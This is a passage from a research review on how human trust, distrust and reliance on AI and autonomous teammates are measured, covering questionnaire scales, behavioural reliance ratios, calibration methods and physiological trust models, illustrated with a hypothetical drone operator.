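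The correlation of −0.95 was calculated across words, so it is weak evidence of how one person feels about one machine. Each participant rated the words for only trust or only distrust, and nobody rated a particular system. The result shows that English speakers treat "trust" and "distrust" as antonyms. "Love" and "hate" would probably give a similar figure, although people can feel both about the same job.

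The method of turning words into statements was also weak. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale, found that it met six of 13 guidelines for building a scale. The reviewers found no definition of trust, no measure of reliability and no test of validity in the 2000 article. They could not tell whether anyone had tested the twelve finished statements or only the words behind them. They also noticed that the word groups behind the statements seem to match the clusters for trust between people. This mismatch may only mean that the 1998 report swapped two captions, because its written description of the clusters for human-machine trust fits the diagram captioned as human-human trust, and vice versa.

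"I am familiar with the system" is the oddest item. The students in the first study had judged "familiarity" unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. An operator can be very familiar with a drone that performs badly. In later data, Wright and colleagues found that this item fits poorly with the rest and should probably be removed.

Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and explained that it could be validated by making a machine perform worse and checking whether people both rely on it less and rate it lower. Many researchers adopted the scale without such a test. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues later reported, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019), that ratings on the scale lean towards the positive end. An average of 5 may therefore reflect less trust than it appears to. The bias matters less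 when comparing two groups, provided it affects both equally.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

The scoring matters because a single average can hide a difference between people. Suppose operators A and B rate the search drone. A gives every trust item a 5 and each of the five distrust items a 4. B gives every trust item a 4, and her distrust ratings sum to 13. Reversing a rating on a scale from 1 to 7 means subtracting it from 8, so the reversed distrust ratings sum to 40 − 20 = 20 for A and 40 − 13 = 27 for B.

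| | Sum of trust items | Sum of reversed distrust items | Average of all 12 | Trust score | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 35 | 20 | 55 / 12 = 4.58 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Operator B | 28 | 27 | 55 / 12 = 4.58 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Operator A scores higher than B on both trust and distrust, but both average 4.58, so a commander who saw only the averages would treat them alike. Perhaps A has seen the drone do well on open ground and badly under trees, while B has hardly used it and has no strong opinion. Since the drone really does perform this way, A's trust may be better calibrated than B's.

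*Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust* (Spain, Bustamente and Bliss, 2008) was the first study to test whether trust and distrust form a single dimension in people who had used a machine. According to Wright and colleagues, 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three trials. The researchers compared a one-factor model with two models that had separate factors for trust and distrust. The model in which trust and distrust are separate but correlated fit best.

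Scharowski and colleagues repeated the test for AI with a much larger sample and registered their plan in advance. They recruited 1,500 people online and kept 1,485, all US residents, after removing unusable responses. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, in which one system worked well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing seemingly without slowing for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system". This gave 2,970 sets of answers for the confirmatory factor analysis.

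| Statistic | Cutoff for good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The single-factor model misses all three fit cutoffs. The two-factor model fits much better, but its RMSEA of 0.103 is still well above the cutoff, so it does not fully account for how people answer. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

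Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 across all the answers. This figure overstates how opposite they were, because it combines answers about good and bad systems, and trust fell while distrust rose whenever the AI failed. The study's averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who had watched the same video. Scharowski and colleagues contrast their −0.70 with the original study's −0.95, but the two are only loosely comparable, because the first is based on people's ratings of an AI and the second on the meanings of words.

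Both scores changed with the AI's performance. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not, and distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. Results for the vehicle were similar. But a chatbot that gets the colour of the sky wrong is an extreme case. These results do not show that the scale would detect a drone's decline from 95 correct labels in 100 to 85, a change an operator needs to notice.

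The best argument against treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes is that all the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. People sometimes misread negative statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Either tendency can split a scale into two factors that reflect only the wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that theory justifies the distinction for trust. They also point out that trust correlated more strongly with positive emotions (0.41) than distrust did (−0.17), whereas distrust correlated more strongly with negative emotions (0.46) than trust did (−0.32). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a general habit of giving high ratings would push all four correlations upwards and produce the same pattern. The order of the items may add to the problem, because the original questionnaire puts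 the five distrust items first.

Wright and colleagues again found two factors, in data that come closer to real teamwork. They combined six US Army studies in which participants worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in a simulated environment, much as the drone's operator does. After cleaning, they had 503 completed questionnaires from about 90 people. Two factors appeared both in the full set and when they kept only one questionnaire per person. But they had discarded a questionnaire as contradictory if most of the trust items and most of the distrust items had the same rating, which may have removed some of the most interesting people. For example, they would have discarded the questionnaire of an operator who gave 5 to nearly everything because she trusted the drone in the open and distrusted it in woodland.

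To separate the effect of wording from that of meaning, researchers would need a scale that includes negatively worded statements about trust, such as "I cannot count on the system", and positively worded ones about the absence of distrust, such as "The system is open about what it does". Until someone has done this convincingly, it remains uncertain whether distrust is a separate attitude. It still makes sense to report two scores, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, because people answer the same twelve items either way, and readers can calculate a single average from the two scores but not the two scores from the average.

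### A three-item version

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, instead averaged all twelve items of the scale into one score. They gave the scale to 540 people in two studies. Each participant read a short story about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan. The application performed well or badly in the first study, and treated the user fairly or unfairly in the second. The researchers also found two factors, although "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both in the first study. They still averaged the items because alpha was 0.94, so the items seemed to measure something similar. A high alpha can't establish this, as the calculation above shows. Their confirmatory analysis can't establish it either, because it compared only two-factor models.

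McGrath and colleagues' more useful contribution is a short form of the scale. Twelve items take too long to answer every few minutes, so researchers usually give the scale only at the end of a task. McGrath and colleagues compared the items on how well each agreed with the others and how well it predicted people's intention to use the AI. They kept three: "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system", with "AI assistant" in place of "system".

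They then tested the short form on new participants, giving about half of them the full scale and half the short one. The table shows average trust in the phone-plan assistant.

| What the story varied | Version | Bad assistant | Good assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 |
| Performance | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| Fairness | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 |
| Fairness | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 |

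The short form detected the difference at least as well as the full scale. This was true even for fairness, where the bad assistant put sponsored plans at the top of the list without telling the customer, although none of the three items mentions honesty or integrity. The short form is therefore suitable for tracking trust through a mission, but researchers cannot tell from a low score whether the operator thinks the drone is incompetent or deceptive.

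The short form also contains no distrust items. Operator A would score 5 and operator B would score 4, and A's greater distrust would not appear. The form's alpha of 0.97 implies that its three items correlate at about 0.9, so they measure nearly the same thing. Having three of them makes the score stable but adds little information.

Both versions predicted people's intention to follow the AI's advice. This test is fairly easy to pass, because "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are similar statements, and participants rated both in the same sitting. McGrath and colleagues say the scales still need testing against actual behaviour, which often differs from what people say they will do.

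The same studies bear on the idea that trust in a machine starts from a person's general propensity to trust. People who readily trust machines trusted the AI more, most consistently when it worked well, but people who readily trust other people mostly did not. Questions about propensity to trust therefore have to specify whether they are about trust in people or in machines.

### What other scales ask

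Some newer scales cover the reasons for trust in more detail. Heather Wojton and her colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. Its nine items are about either understanding, such as whether the person knows the system's capabilities and limits, or performance, such as whether the system works consistently. These two groups correspond roughly to Lee and See's process and performance. An operator who scores high on performance and low on understanding trusts the drone for its results without knowing when it is likely to fail, which training could teach.

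Kristin Schaefer's 40-item Trust Perception Scale-HRI was written for human-robot interaction. People estimate how often, as a percentage, a robot will behave in a certain way, such as acting consistently. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes it as taking the person, the robot and the environment into account, and used it before and after people supervised a robot that sometimes asked them for help. Average trust was 44 beforehand, 50.7 after people worked with a version of the robot that took their trust into account, and 44.9 after they worked with a version that did not. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the rise from 44 to 50.7 narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.055). Because the answers are percentages, researchers can study calibration by comparing a person's estimate for a single item with how often the robot really behaved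 that way.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, consists of single words. In its original version, people rate how well 16 words describe a robot, in four groups called reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. The first two groups measure trust in the robot's capacity, and the other two measure moral trust. Unlike other scales, it also lets people answer that a word does not fit, so an operator who finds it meaningless to call a drone sincere does not have to invent a rating.

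A more detailed trust scale may not be more sensitive. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared Ullman and Malle's measure with another validated questionnaire and with a single question, in a scenario about sorting COVID-19 patients by urgency. All three detected changes in trust equally well. One question may be enough if researchers only want to know when an operator's trust dropped, but the longer scales are more useful for finding out why.

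### Do these scales suit teams?

An AI teammate can work well and still be a poor partner, for example if it finds vehicles accurately but never reports when it is unsure of a label. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) evaluated trust surveys for this reason, out of concern that surveys written for human relationships or for automation may miss what is specific to teams of people and machines. The same conference proceedings include a corrigendum (2025), which anyone using the study's results should consult.

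Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, wrote two new scales for aspects of teamwork that trust scales leave out. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale concerns how good a partner the AI was during one task. Its items started from eight qualities of a good partner that Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Matthew Johnson had listed. A good partner

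- makes its state and intentions visible,
- lets others follow its progress and signals problems,
- communicates informatively and politely,
- knows its own limits,
- behaves reliably,
- accepts direction,
- concentrates on what matters most,
- coordinates its work with that of others.

Bradshaw and Johnson also developed coactive design, and two of its three requirements, observability and directability, appear on this list. Researchers could therefore use the scale to check whether people who work with a machine built on those principles find it more cooperative.

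The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether a person feels part of a team with the AI. Attig and colleagues expect this feeling to grow over repeated tasks. The scale's three parts cover the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and support, and the AI's contribution and support. The second part is unusual, since trust scales are almost entirely about the machine. An operator who only confirms labels might rate the drone highly without feeling that she and the drone are doing anything together.

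The theory behind this scale defines cooperation as giving something up so that someone else benefits. This definition fits people better than machines, because it is unclear what a drone gives up when it checks a field a second time. Attig and colleagues avoid the difficulty by measuring only what the person perceives. They also think people must see the AI as pursuing its own goals to some degree before they can feel part of a team with it.

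Three studies tested the cooperation scales with 409 participants altogether, using a cooperative card game, conversations with a large language model and a decision-support system. Both scales distinguished between better and worse partners. Versions for human partners let researchers compare an AI with a person in the same role. The evidence is promising but thin. Scharowski and colleagues wanted at least 700 responses in each of their four groups because factor analysis needs large samples, whereas the cooperation scales were tested on far fewer people across three quite different settings. The new scales also don't replace a measure of trust, since an operator may find the drone communicative and easy to direct and still doubt its labels.

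*Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* argues that researchers need measures of team trust once teams grow beyond one person and one machine. In a team of two people and two drones, each person can trust or distrust three teammates, so even a short questionnaire has to cover six relationships. The average across all six could be high even if the gunner distrusts one of the drones and ignores everything it puts on the map. Researchers have also written a trust questionnaire specifically for soldiers, which belongs with the field studies.

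Working in a team can also make people less candid. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, as one of the limits of self-report. For example, an operator whose commander chose the drone may not want to write that she finds it deceptive. Internal consistency checks would not expose this, because someone who hides her doubts on every item gives consistent answers.

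## Measuring reliance and calibration from what people do

An operator who won't write on a questionnaire that she finds the drone deceptive may still open the video every time the drone reports an enemy vehicle. Researchers can easily log this behaviour, but explaining it is harder. Kohn and colleagues call this an inverse problem, in which a researcher sees an action and has to infer which of several possible causes produced it.

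### What the common measures record

Agreement is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the machine's. If the operator accepts four labels and rejects one, her agreement rate is 0.8, and some researchers would report this as her level of trust. But an operator who sees a tank in the video would label it "enemy" and match the drone's answer even if she ignored the drone.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how often people switch to the machine's answer when their own first answer was different. This requires a record of the first answer, and it doesn't show whether the switch was an improvement.

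Sometimes researchers have no answer to compare. When a drone flies itself, for example, the operator relies on it by doing nothing, so researchers count how often she takes over. They usually interpret a takeover as distrust, and may interpret it the same way when she takes a photograph by hand that the drone could have taken. When she delegates, she instead hands over a task she could do herself. Kohn and colleagues consider delegation a stronger sign of trust than passive reliance because the person has to act. Counting takeovers may miss mild distrust, since operators seem to dislike switching between manual and automatic control and may tolerate small doubts to avoid it.

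An operator may also leave the drone alone for reasons unrelated to trust. She may be too busy to watch it, or too poorly trained to take over. If nothing else can search the valley before dark, she has to rely on the drone whatever she thinks of it. High stakes have the opposite effect, making people rely more on themselves.

Checking an AI's work usually counts as a sign of distrust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some support for this. In its experiment, participants could use an AI's explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, and those who used the explanations more tended to report relying on it more. Reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often people followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425).

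How often people check also depends on how much time or effort it takes. Some experimenters add an artificial penalty, such as 30 seconds for each check. Kohn and colleagues also mention evidence that people with too little to do may check routinely, so an operator who is only bored during a quiet shift could seem to have lost trust.

Timing measures are easy to misread because a long delay can indicate either doubt or trust. When the drone proposes a label, slow acceptance suggests doubt. Quick acceptance suggests trust, but the operator may also accept quickly because the image is clear. When the drone is flying itself and an alarm sounds, a slow reaction suggests high trust, because the operator had probably stopped paying attention. The evidence on reaction times is mixed, and some researchers advise caution in using them.

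Experimenters can reduce these problems by controlling workload and risk and by also asking participants about their trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend this combination but say that few studies check their behavioural measures this way. They also warn against comparing agreement rates with takeover rates. A person can simply reject a suggestion they doubt, but doubting an autonomous system means having to decide whether to take over the whole task.

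### Answering twice

An operator who agrees with the drone 94% of the time may be doing her job well or badly, depending on which labels were wrong. To tell which, researchers need to know what she would have done without the drone. They usually use a two-step design, in which the person answers, sees the machine's answer, and then keeps or changes her own. The design comes from research on how people use human advisers. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used it to define two ratios, developing a proposal from *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

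The ratios leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the AI or on herself. They use the cases in which only one of the two was right:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right that end correct. A low value indicates under-reliance.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong that end correct. A low value indicates over-reliance.

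Suppose two operators, A and B, each classify 100 vehicles as enemy or not. They give the same first answers, see the same answers from the drone, and change their minds only when the drone disagrees with them.

| Who was right at first | Cases | A ends right | B ends right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operator and drone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the drone | 30 | 27 | 21 |
| Only the operator | 15 | 3 | 12 |
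| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 83 |

The usual measures of the same behaviour give very different pictures of the two operators.

| Measure | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the drone's | 94 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Switches when the drone disagreed | 39 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Relative AI reliance | 27/30 = 0.90 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| Relative self-reliance | 3/15 = 0.20 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
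| Final accuracy | 80% | 83% |

A relies on the drone more than B and makes three more mistakes. She scores 80%, the same as if she had copied the drone every time, so her own judgement added nothing overall. B does better than both the drone alone (80%) and her own first answers (65%). Researchers call this complementary team performance, and it is the main reason for having a person and a machine work on the same decision.

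Making A more suspicious of the drone would not necessarily help. Suppose she comes to distrust it in general and follows it only half the time, at random, when it disagrees with her. Her relative self-reliance rises from 0.20 to about 0.50, but her relative AI reliance falls from 0.90 to about 0.50, and her final accuracy drops to 72.5% on average. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that a lower willingness to rely on a machine also reduces reliance on its correct answers.

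### What the two ratios leave out

The ratios do not determine how accurate a person will be. Suppose the drone improves, so that it alone is right in 40 cases and the operator alone is right in only 5, while the other cases stay the same. With their old ratios, A now gets 87 answers right and B gets 82. B still has the higher average of the two ratios, but the cases in which B does better than A have become rare. Both would have done better by always copying the drone, which is now right 90% of the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn against conflating reliance with decision quality, since different ways of relying on an AI affect that quality differently.

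Improving the drone also makes relative self-reliance harder to measure. One different decision changes the ratio by about 7 percentage points when there are 15 cases in which the operator is right and the drone is wrong, but by 20 points when there are only 5. Experimenters can plant more errors to get a steadier figure, but participants then work with a worse machine than people would normally use.

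An operator can also score low despite good judgement. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which do not. If the drone fails mostly under trees, an operator can learn to doubt it there. If nothing distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones, her best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the drone or herself. If that is the drone, her relative self-reliance would be zero, even though she could not have done better. Schemmer and colleagues therefore intend the ratios for tasks in which a good share of the errors are systematic.

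Both ratios also treat all mistakes alike. A single wrong answer has the same effect on the score whether it misses a tank or marks a farmer's tractor as a target. A commander would want to know which mistakes the operator corrected as well as how many.

The excluded cases can matter too. In five of the 100, the drone repeated the operator's mistake and may have made her more confident in it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An operator could therefore score well on both ratios and still be likely to miss the errors that she and the drone share.

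Finally, asking for a first answer may change how people behave. It makes the operator study the video before she sees the label, whereas in normal use the label might be on the screen from the start. She may also feel committed to an answer she has just given. The two-step design may therefore underestimate how readily a hurried operator accepts the label.

### What the 2026 review found

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The review kept 22 studies from 729 search results, and in 20 of them participants answered in two or more steps. The studies defined appropriate reliance in three ways.

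Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only people's final answers. Another ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues or similar ones. The remaining two used the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. It compares first and final answers in every case, including those where the person and machine initially agreed, to see whether the machine's influence helped or harmed.

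"Over-reliance" can therefore refer to different quantities. On the traditional view, operator A over-relied whenever the drone was wrong and she ended up with its answer, which happened in 17 of the 20 cases in which the drone was wrong, or 85%. The formula in the review's appendix counts only the cases in which a person changed a correct first answer to a wrong one, and divides them by all cases of initial disagreement. By that formula, A's over-reliance is 12 out of 45, or 27%. Readers who compare over-reliance rates across studies need to check which cases each study counted.

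For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If she estimates 20 vehicles, the drone reports 40, and she settles on 25, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. The formula in the review's appendix swaps the numerator and denominator. Like a switching rate, the weight measures how much the advice influenced someone but not whether it should have.

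Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no clear effect. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer, tended to help, and so did second opinions. Showing similar examples or the AI's uncertainty made no clear difference. The tally is only a rough guide to what works, because its negative results include difficult tasks and poor first impressions of the AI, which are circumstances rather than attempts to improve reliance.

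Explanations have been studied most, and their effects are just as inconsistent. Schemmer and colleagues list earlier experiments in which highlighting the features behind an AI's answer improved reliance, worsened it or had no effect. An explanation can help a person accept a correct answer or notice a wrong one, and Visser and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on the first.

A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. But participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore came from cases where the AI was right. If an AI is usually right,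 anything that makes people agree with it more will tend to raise their score, even if they are no better at recognising its mistakes.

The review is also limited as evidence about trained operators, because the participants in 20 of its 22 studies were novices, mostly online workers doing tasks such as judging hotel reviews or identifying birds. About half of the studies list this as a weakness. Seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Novices may follow bad advice because they can't recognise it, whereas an experienced operator can judge a blurred vehicle for herself. Her expertise might also make her too quick to dismiss the drone, but only eight of the studies measured under-reliance separately, compared with 13 for over-reliance.

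### Measuring calibration

The two ratios score individual decisions. To assess calibration, researchers need to measure both the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness, and they need a way to compare the two. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust. It excluded studies that showed only that an explanation raised trust, because whether the rise was justified depends on how good the system was.

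Researchers most often have some participants work with a reliable machine and others with an unreliable one, and treat trust as calibrated if the reliable machine gets higher trust ratings. This shows that people noticed the difference, but not that they trusted either machine the right amount. If operators rate their trust at 6 out of 7 for a drone that is right 90% of the time, and at 5 for one that is right 60% of the time, the order is correct, but they may still trust the worse drone far too much.

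Other studies correlate trust with reliability, sometimes by changing the machine's reliability while the same people use it. Suppose operators rate their trust in three drones at 6.8, 6.9 and 7.0, and the drones are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. The correlation is 1, even though the operators trust the worst drone almost as much as the best. People whose trust responds strongly to changes in reliability may instead overreact, for example by abandoning a good drone after a few mistakes.

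A stricter method compares what people do with what they should ideally have done. Wischnewski and colleagues found it in 18 papers. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could check each image themselves or hand it over to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could work out how many images a well-calibrated person would hand over. Given the aid's reliability, handing over 18 images could count as over-trust and handing over only 10 as under-trust.

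The ideal depends on what mistakes and checks cost. If a label has a probability *p* of being wrong, an uncaught error costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and always catches the error, checking is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

Suppose a check takes the operator 20 seconds and an uncaught error adds 200 seconds of work later. She should then check any label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If 5% of a drone's labels are wrong on open ground and 40% are wrong under trees, she should accept the labels on open ground and check those under trees. If an uncaught error adds 4,000 seconds of work, the threshold falls to 0.5% and she should check every label.

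This method gives researchers a clear standard, but like other behavioural measures, it doesn't show why people act as they do. An operator who accepts too many labels under trees may overestimate the drone, or she may simply want less work. To tell which, researchers can ask her how often she thinks the drone is right under trees. If she answers "about 60%" and still accepts its labels without checking, her beliefs are accurate and something else explains her behaviour.

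Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Wischnewski and colleagues found 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Few studies recruited experts, even for tasks that require expertise, and in some studies students screened luggage for weapons. Participants who are paid for good decisions have something to lose from a mistake, but much less than a baggage screener or a drone operator would.

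### When a teammate takes a chain of actions

The two-step design works best with separate questions that each have a known answer, but an AI teammate may carry out a long series of actions. Suppose the operator tells the drone to search a valley. It plans a route, skips a field that it classifies as empty, follows a truck for ten minutes, and leaves out the last farm to save its battery. She gave no first answer about any of these choices, so researchers can't tell whether she switched. They could stop the drone before each step and ask what she would do, but then she would be doing the planning that the drone was supposed to take over.

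It may also be unclear which steps were right. Whether a vehicle is a tank has a definite answer, but whether the drone should have followed the truck depends partly on what it would have found at the farm, which nobody can now check. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed measures of appropriate reliance mostly on classification tasks with fixed answers. They say generative AI often has no single correct output and may need different measures, which researchers have hardly explored. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* deals with a similar problem in personal and moral advice, and examines which AI adviser people choose when the advisers differ in how closely their conclusions and values match people's own.

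The steps also depend on one another. If they were independent, and each of a search's 20 steps had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An operator who let that search run would, on average, accept 19 good decisions and one bad one. Calling her reliance on the whole search appropriate or inappropriate would lose most of this information. She might also accept the route but tell the drone to fly lower, which is neither following nor overruling it. Raees and Papangelis say there has been little research on people who can change or contest what an AI proposes.

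Delegation also leaves fewer decisions to measure. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people who delegate a task must accept or reject the system as a whole. An operator who labels 100 vehicles gives researchers 100 decisions, but one who sends the drone into the valley and waits may give them only one. Her trust may change several times during the flight without affecting that decision. Most studies in the 2026 review measured single interactions, and Raees and Papangelis call for more research on how reliance changes as people gain experience and the system's performance varies.

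Researchers could recover some of the missing information in a simulator. They could plant a mistake in the drone's plan and record whether the operator notices it, how many steps pass before she intervenes, and how much damage is done by then. They would know the right answer at that step, but only for the kinds of mistake they thought of. They could also ask for her own choice at a few random steps, or have experts judge a sample of the drone's steps afterwards without knowing what she did. The experts might disagree, especially about choices such as following the truck. In real work, it is much easier to record how often people approve or interrupt a machine, but those rates measure how much people rely on it, not whether they were right to.

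## Physiological signals, and how far the measures agree

A rating taken after the drone's flight can't show how the operator's trust changed during it, and asking her every few minutes would make her look away from the video. Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, point out that such interruptions can harm performance, which can change trust. Answering the questions might also change how much the operator relies on the drone afterwards, which Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test.

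Physiological sensors avoid these interruptions, but researchers have to turn the readings into an estimate of trust. They usually ask people to rate their trust while wearing the sensors, then fit a statistical model that predicts the ratings from the readings. Two studies from 2025 show what this approach can achieve, though they are not fully independent because three researchers worked on both.

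### A model built on six kinds of sensor

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could ignore a classification, or open a review screen that showed the data and the system's confidence, and then agree or disagree. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so checking the system took time away from the map.

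Each participant came to the laboratory on four days and worked with a different version of the system each day. Two versions were right 84% of the time and the other two 67%. At each level of reliability, one version explained its confidence in natural language and the other in terse, robotic phrases. Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants rated on a slider how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". This produced 2,304 ratings.

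The sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements. Two more measured the brain: electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, and near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track oxygen in the brain's blood. The researchers added "embedded measures", mostly taken from button clicks, such as how many classifications a person reviewed. They also included answers to a background survey. From about 680 candidate features, a selection method called LASSO dropped the less useful ones, and the rest went into a linear regression:

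trust = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β*ₚxₚ*

To test the model, Rindfuss and colleagues held out one of the six trials in every session, fitted the model to the other five and predicted the ratings in the held-out trial. They repeated this with ten random splits. The average Q² was 0.64, where

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average rating)

A Q² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average rating every time, and 1 means they are perfect. The typical error was 0.13 on a slider from 0 to 1. Together these figures imply that guessing the average would have given an error of about 0.21.

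This test used new trials from people whose other trials were in the training data. When Rindfuss and colleagues left out all of a person's data, the predictions got worse, though they do not report by how much. A new operator would probably have to wear the sensors and rate her trust for several sessions before the model was much use.

Some participants gave high ratings throughout and others gave low ones, so a model that had learned only each person's usual rating would beat a guess of the overall average. The fitted model could have learned these usual ratings, because the version built on all the data kept 14 features from the background survey, more than enough to tell 12 people apart. Without a comparison against each person's own average, it is unclear how much of the 0.64 reflects changes in trust over time. The plotted predictions do generally rise and fall with the ratings, but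 they are least accurate for the people whose ratings varied the most.

The study also does not show how much the sensors contributed, because the researchers did not compare the full model with one that used only clicks and background answers. One embedded measure was itself a self-report, in which participants rated after each trial how much they had relied on the system. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could wear all six kinds of sensor at work and suggest testing how few would be enough.

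### A model built on brain networks

Bales and colleagues used only EEG. Ten students worked with a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack, in a scenario set aboard the International Space Station. The student put four cubes in the requested order, and the arm then placed them. Over 20 trials, the arm's accuracy varied at random between 90% and 30%. Students could move a trust slider whenever they wanted to, and the task never paused for a rating. They moved the slider between 66 and 281 times in about an hour.

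Most earlier EEG research on trust used signal power, which is the strength of the brain's oscillations at each frequency. Bales and colleagues suspected that trust depends more on how brain regions interact, so they examined whether oscillations at different electrodes kept in step. Phase is an oscillation's position in its cycle, and Δφ is the difference in phase between two electrodes. Over *N* moments, their synchrony is

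ψ = (1/*N*) |Σ e^(*i*Δφ)|

It equals 1 if the difference stays constant and is near 0 if the difference drifts at random. The researchers calculated it over 0.4-second windows for pairs of the 62 electrodes and counted a link wherever it exceeded 0.89. The links form a network that changes from moment to moment. The researchers summarised this network with five numbers, including density (the share of possible links that exist) and transitivity (the tendency of linked electrodes to form triangles).

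The researchers built eight linear models for each student, one based on signal power and seven based on networks covering different parts of the head. They fitted each model to a random 90% of the student's data and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this 1,000 times. This is an easier test than the one Rindfuss and colleagues used, because a test rating could come from seconds before or after a rating used to fit the model, when both the brain signals and the slider were probably much the same.

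For all ten students, the model using the network over the frontal and central areas had a smaller error than the baseline model, which used signal power. The median improvement was about 0.03 on a slider from 0 to 1. One student's improvement was far larger, at 0.52, but the published figures imply that the baseline's error for this student was about 0.78. A model that always answered 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5, so the baseline had failed for this student and beating it proves little. Each model also had 30 features, and only about 59 ratings were available to fit the model for the student who gave 66.

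The results suggest that network features predict a person's trust ratings somewhat better than signal power does. They do not show that EEG can detect trust in someone who has never rated it. Movement may also explain part of the result, because students reported their trust by moving a mouse, and Bales and colleagues associate the frontal-central region with motor control.

### What the models learn to predict

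Researchers turn to physiology because questionnaires are flawed, but both of these models learned from questionnaire answers. Suppose the drone's operator rates her trust too high because her commander chose the drone. The more accurately a model fitted to her ratings predicts them, the more closely it reproduces the inflation. Such a model can't correct her ratings, though it can estimate her trust between them.

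Rindfuss and colleagues compared their slider with the twelve-item scale by Jian and colleagues and found close agreement (adjusted R² = 0.72). This shows that one quick question can substitute for a longer questionnaire, but neither measures trust directly. Problems with the scale, such as its uncertain treatment of distrust, also carry over to the model.

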